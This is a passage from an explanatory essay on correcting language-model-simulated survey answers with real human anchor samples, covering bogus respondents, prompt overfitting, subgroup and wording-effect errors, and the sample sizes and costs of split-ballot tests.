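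The anchor sample needs to have the same average gap between simulated and real answers as the public, even if its opinions differ. If it includes only people who follow AI news, and the simulation is 9 points too high for them but 15 points too high for everyone else, subtracting 9 points will leave the estimate for the public too high. A random sample of the whole population avoids this problem, apart from errors caused by chance or by people declining to take part.

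Online polls that anyone can join can also include bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways to screen them out, and one of them, matching respondents to voter records, increased the error by removing genuine people. Suppose that 5% of the 400 respondents are bogus and say yes to everything, while 51% of the genuine ones say yes. The human average becomes 0.95 × 51% + 5% ≈ 53.5%, and simulated answers corrected with it inherit the full 2.5-point error.

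Some of the bogus respondents may be language models. Pew Research Center says that opt-in polls are vulnerable to people who use AI to fake answers at scale, and that it avoids this problem by drawing its samples from a list of home addresses. If AI wrote many of the answers in an anchor sample, researchers would partly be comparing one simulation with another. The two would probably agree more often than a simulation agrees with people, so the method would look more accurate as the share of AI-written answers grew.

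A good anchor sample can also produce a wrong correction if a team has already used it to revise the prompt. Suppose the company revises its persona prompt until the gap among the 400 people falls from 9 points to 3. If the same changes reduce the gap among the other 10,000 only to 7, then subtracting 3 leaves the estimate 4 points too high. The company can avoid this by revising the prompt with some of the 400 people and calculating the correction with the rest.

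A single correction doesn't fix the figures for separate groups. If a simulation is 4 points too high for three-quarters of the public and 24 points too high for the rest, the average gap is 9 points. Subtracting 9 points from every figure corrects the total but leaves the larger group 5 points too low and the smaller one 15 points too high. Each group needs its own correction, based on real answers from its members. With 100 people from the smaller group, the standard error for that group would be about 5 points, or somewhat less if the simulation predicts their answers well.

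### The correction applies to the wording people were asked

An anchor sample corrects the answer to one exact wording. In the invented question about an elderly man's payment, 62% of the public supported "hold the payment for a day" and 48% supported "overrule him and hold the payment for a day". The company might ask real people only about the first wording, then use the gap between their answers and the simulated ones to correct both simulated results.

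| | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated support for "hold" | 62% | 74% |
| Gap from the public's 62% | 0 points | 12 points |
| Simulated support for "overrule" | 70% | 60% |
| "Overrule" after subtracting the gap | 70% | 48% |
| Public's support for "overrule" | 48% | 48% |

The correction works perfectly for Simulation 2, which started with the larger error. For Simulation 1, which seemed to need no correction, the result for "overrule" is 22 points too high. If *v* is the wording people answered and *w* is the new one, the error that remains is

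[*m*(*w*) − *m*(*v*)] − [*h*(*w*) − *h*(*v*)]

or the simulated wording effect minus the real one. Carrying a correction from one wording to another is safe only if the simulation already reproduces the pattern across wordings. The anchor sample can't show whether it does, because everyone in it read the same sentence.

A correction is also hard to transfer from one question to another. With the same model, personas and prompt, THESEUS had an average error of 1.8 points on voting for Congress and 12.8 on awareness of the strike in Venezuela. A company that checked its simulation on a familiar political question and assumed a similar error on questions about AI could be badly wrong.

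Correcting training data with real answers has the same limit, because it can make a simulation as sensitive to wording as the public is but no less sensitive. Mazeika and colleagues could have asked real people about a random sample of the 12,746 pairs of outcomes their simulated citizens voted on. If the simulated citizens favoured personal benefits over public ones by 7 points more than real people did, the researchers could have subtracted 7 points from the targets for all pairs of that kind. This would remove the part of the model's reaction to being asked which outcome it would "prefer" that real people don't share. But the real people would have read the same word, and if it tilts their answers toward personal benefits too, the corrected targets would keep that tilt.

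### Testing the wording effect itself

To correct for wording, the anchor sample has to contain more than one wording. The company can combine it with a split-ballot experiment:

1. Draw a random sample of the public, and assign each person at random to one of the two wordings. Nobody answers both, because the first would influence the second.
2. Simulate every person under both wordings, from a profile that leaves out the person's answer.
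3. Correct the simulated result for each wording with the people who answered that wording.
4. Subtract one wording's real result from the other's to get the real wording effect, and compare it with the simulated one.

This takes many more interviews than a single percentage does. The difference between two halves is less certain than either half, and each half contains only half of the people. If about half of the public says yes, a total of *n* interviews measures the wording effect with a standard error of roughly

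1/√*n*

or 5 points for 400 people. Such a survey could tell the real drop of 14 points in the example from Simulation 1's rise of 8. It could not reliably tell a drop of 14 from a drop of 8.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a wording effect of size *d* at the usual 5% threshold, each half needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / *d*²

people. The table gives the totals for both halves, with the cost at Verasight's approximate price of $4.50 per interview. A sample drawn from home addresses would usually cost more.

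| Wording effect to detect | Interviews in total | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 21 points (Rugg's "forbid" and "not allow") | 178 | $800 |
| 10 points | 785 | $3,500 |
| 5 points | 3,140 | $14,000 |
| 3 points | 8,720 | $39,000 |
| 2 points | 19,620 | $88,000 |

Showing that a rewording is neutral, meaning that it shifts answers by less than 5 points, takes slightly more people than detecting a 5-point shift. If "a day" and "24 hours" really get identical answers, the company needs about 3,430 interviews for an 80% chance of showing that the rewording is neutral. A survey of 400 that finds "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence of neutrality, because it would usually miss a 5-point shift.

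Simulated answers can reduce the number of real interviews needed, but only if they predict how individuals answer. Detecting a 5-point effect takes 3,140 interviews without simulated answers. With many simulated people, that falls to about 2,050 if the correlation between simulated and real answers is 0.59, but only to about 3,010 if it is 0.2.

One interview can cover many principles, so the design costs less than it appears to from the table. Participants in Huang and colleagues' project cast an average of 38 votes each, so 20 questions per person is reasonable. Testing two wordings of all 95 principles at the 5-point level would take 95 × 3,140 answers, or about 15,000 interviews at 20 answers each, for some $67,000. If only 20 of the principles are close enough to the cutoff for wording to matter, a single round of 3,140 interviews would cover them all. The company should randomize the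 question order for each person, so that a principle doesn't always follow the same one. With 95 tests, it should expect about five false alarms at the 5% threshold.

The simulation can help decide which wordings to test on real people. GPT-4 predicted the direction of effects in real survey experiments well, so a pair of wordings that shifts the simulated answers is a sensible candidate. But testing only these pairs would miss the wording effects that the simulation fails to predict, so the test should also include some pairs chosen at random from those that didn't shift the simulated answers.

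After 20 such pairs, the company would also know how far to trust the simulation on a pair that people haven't seen. Suppose the simulated wording effects miss the real ones in both directions, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 3,140 interviews, about 1.8 points of that is sampling error in the human results, and removing it leaves

√(5² − 1.8²) = 4.7 points

For a similar new pair, the simulated wording effect would then have a margin of error of about 9 points. That is accurate enough to warn the company about a phrase like "overrule him", but too rough to tell whether a principle with 57% support would have reached 60% with different wording.
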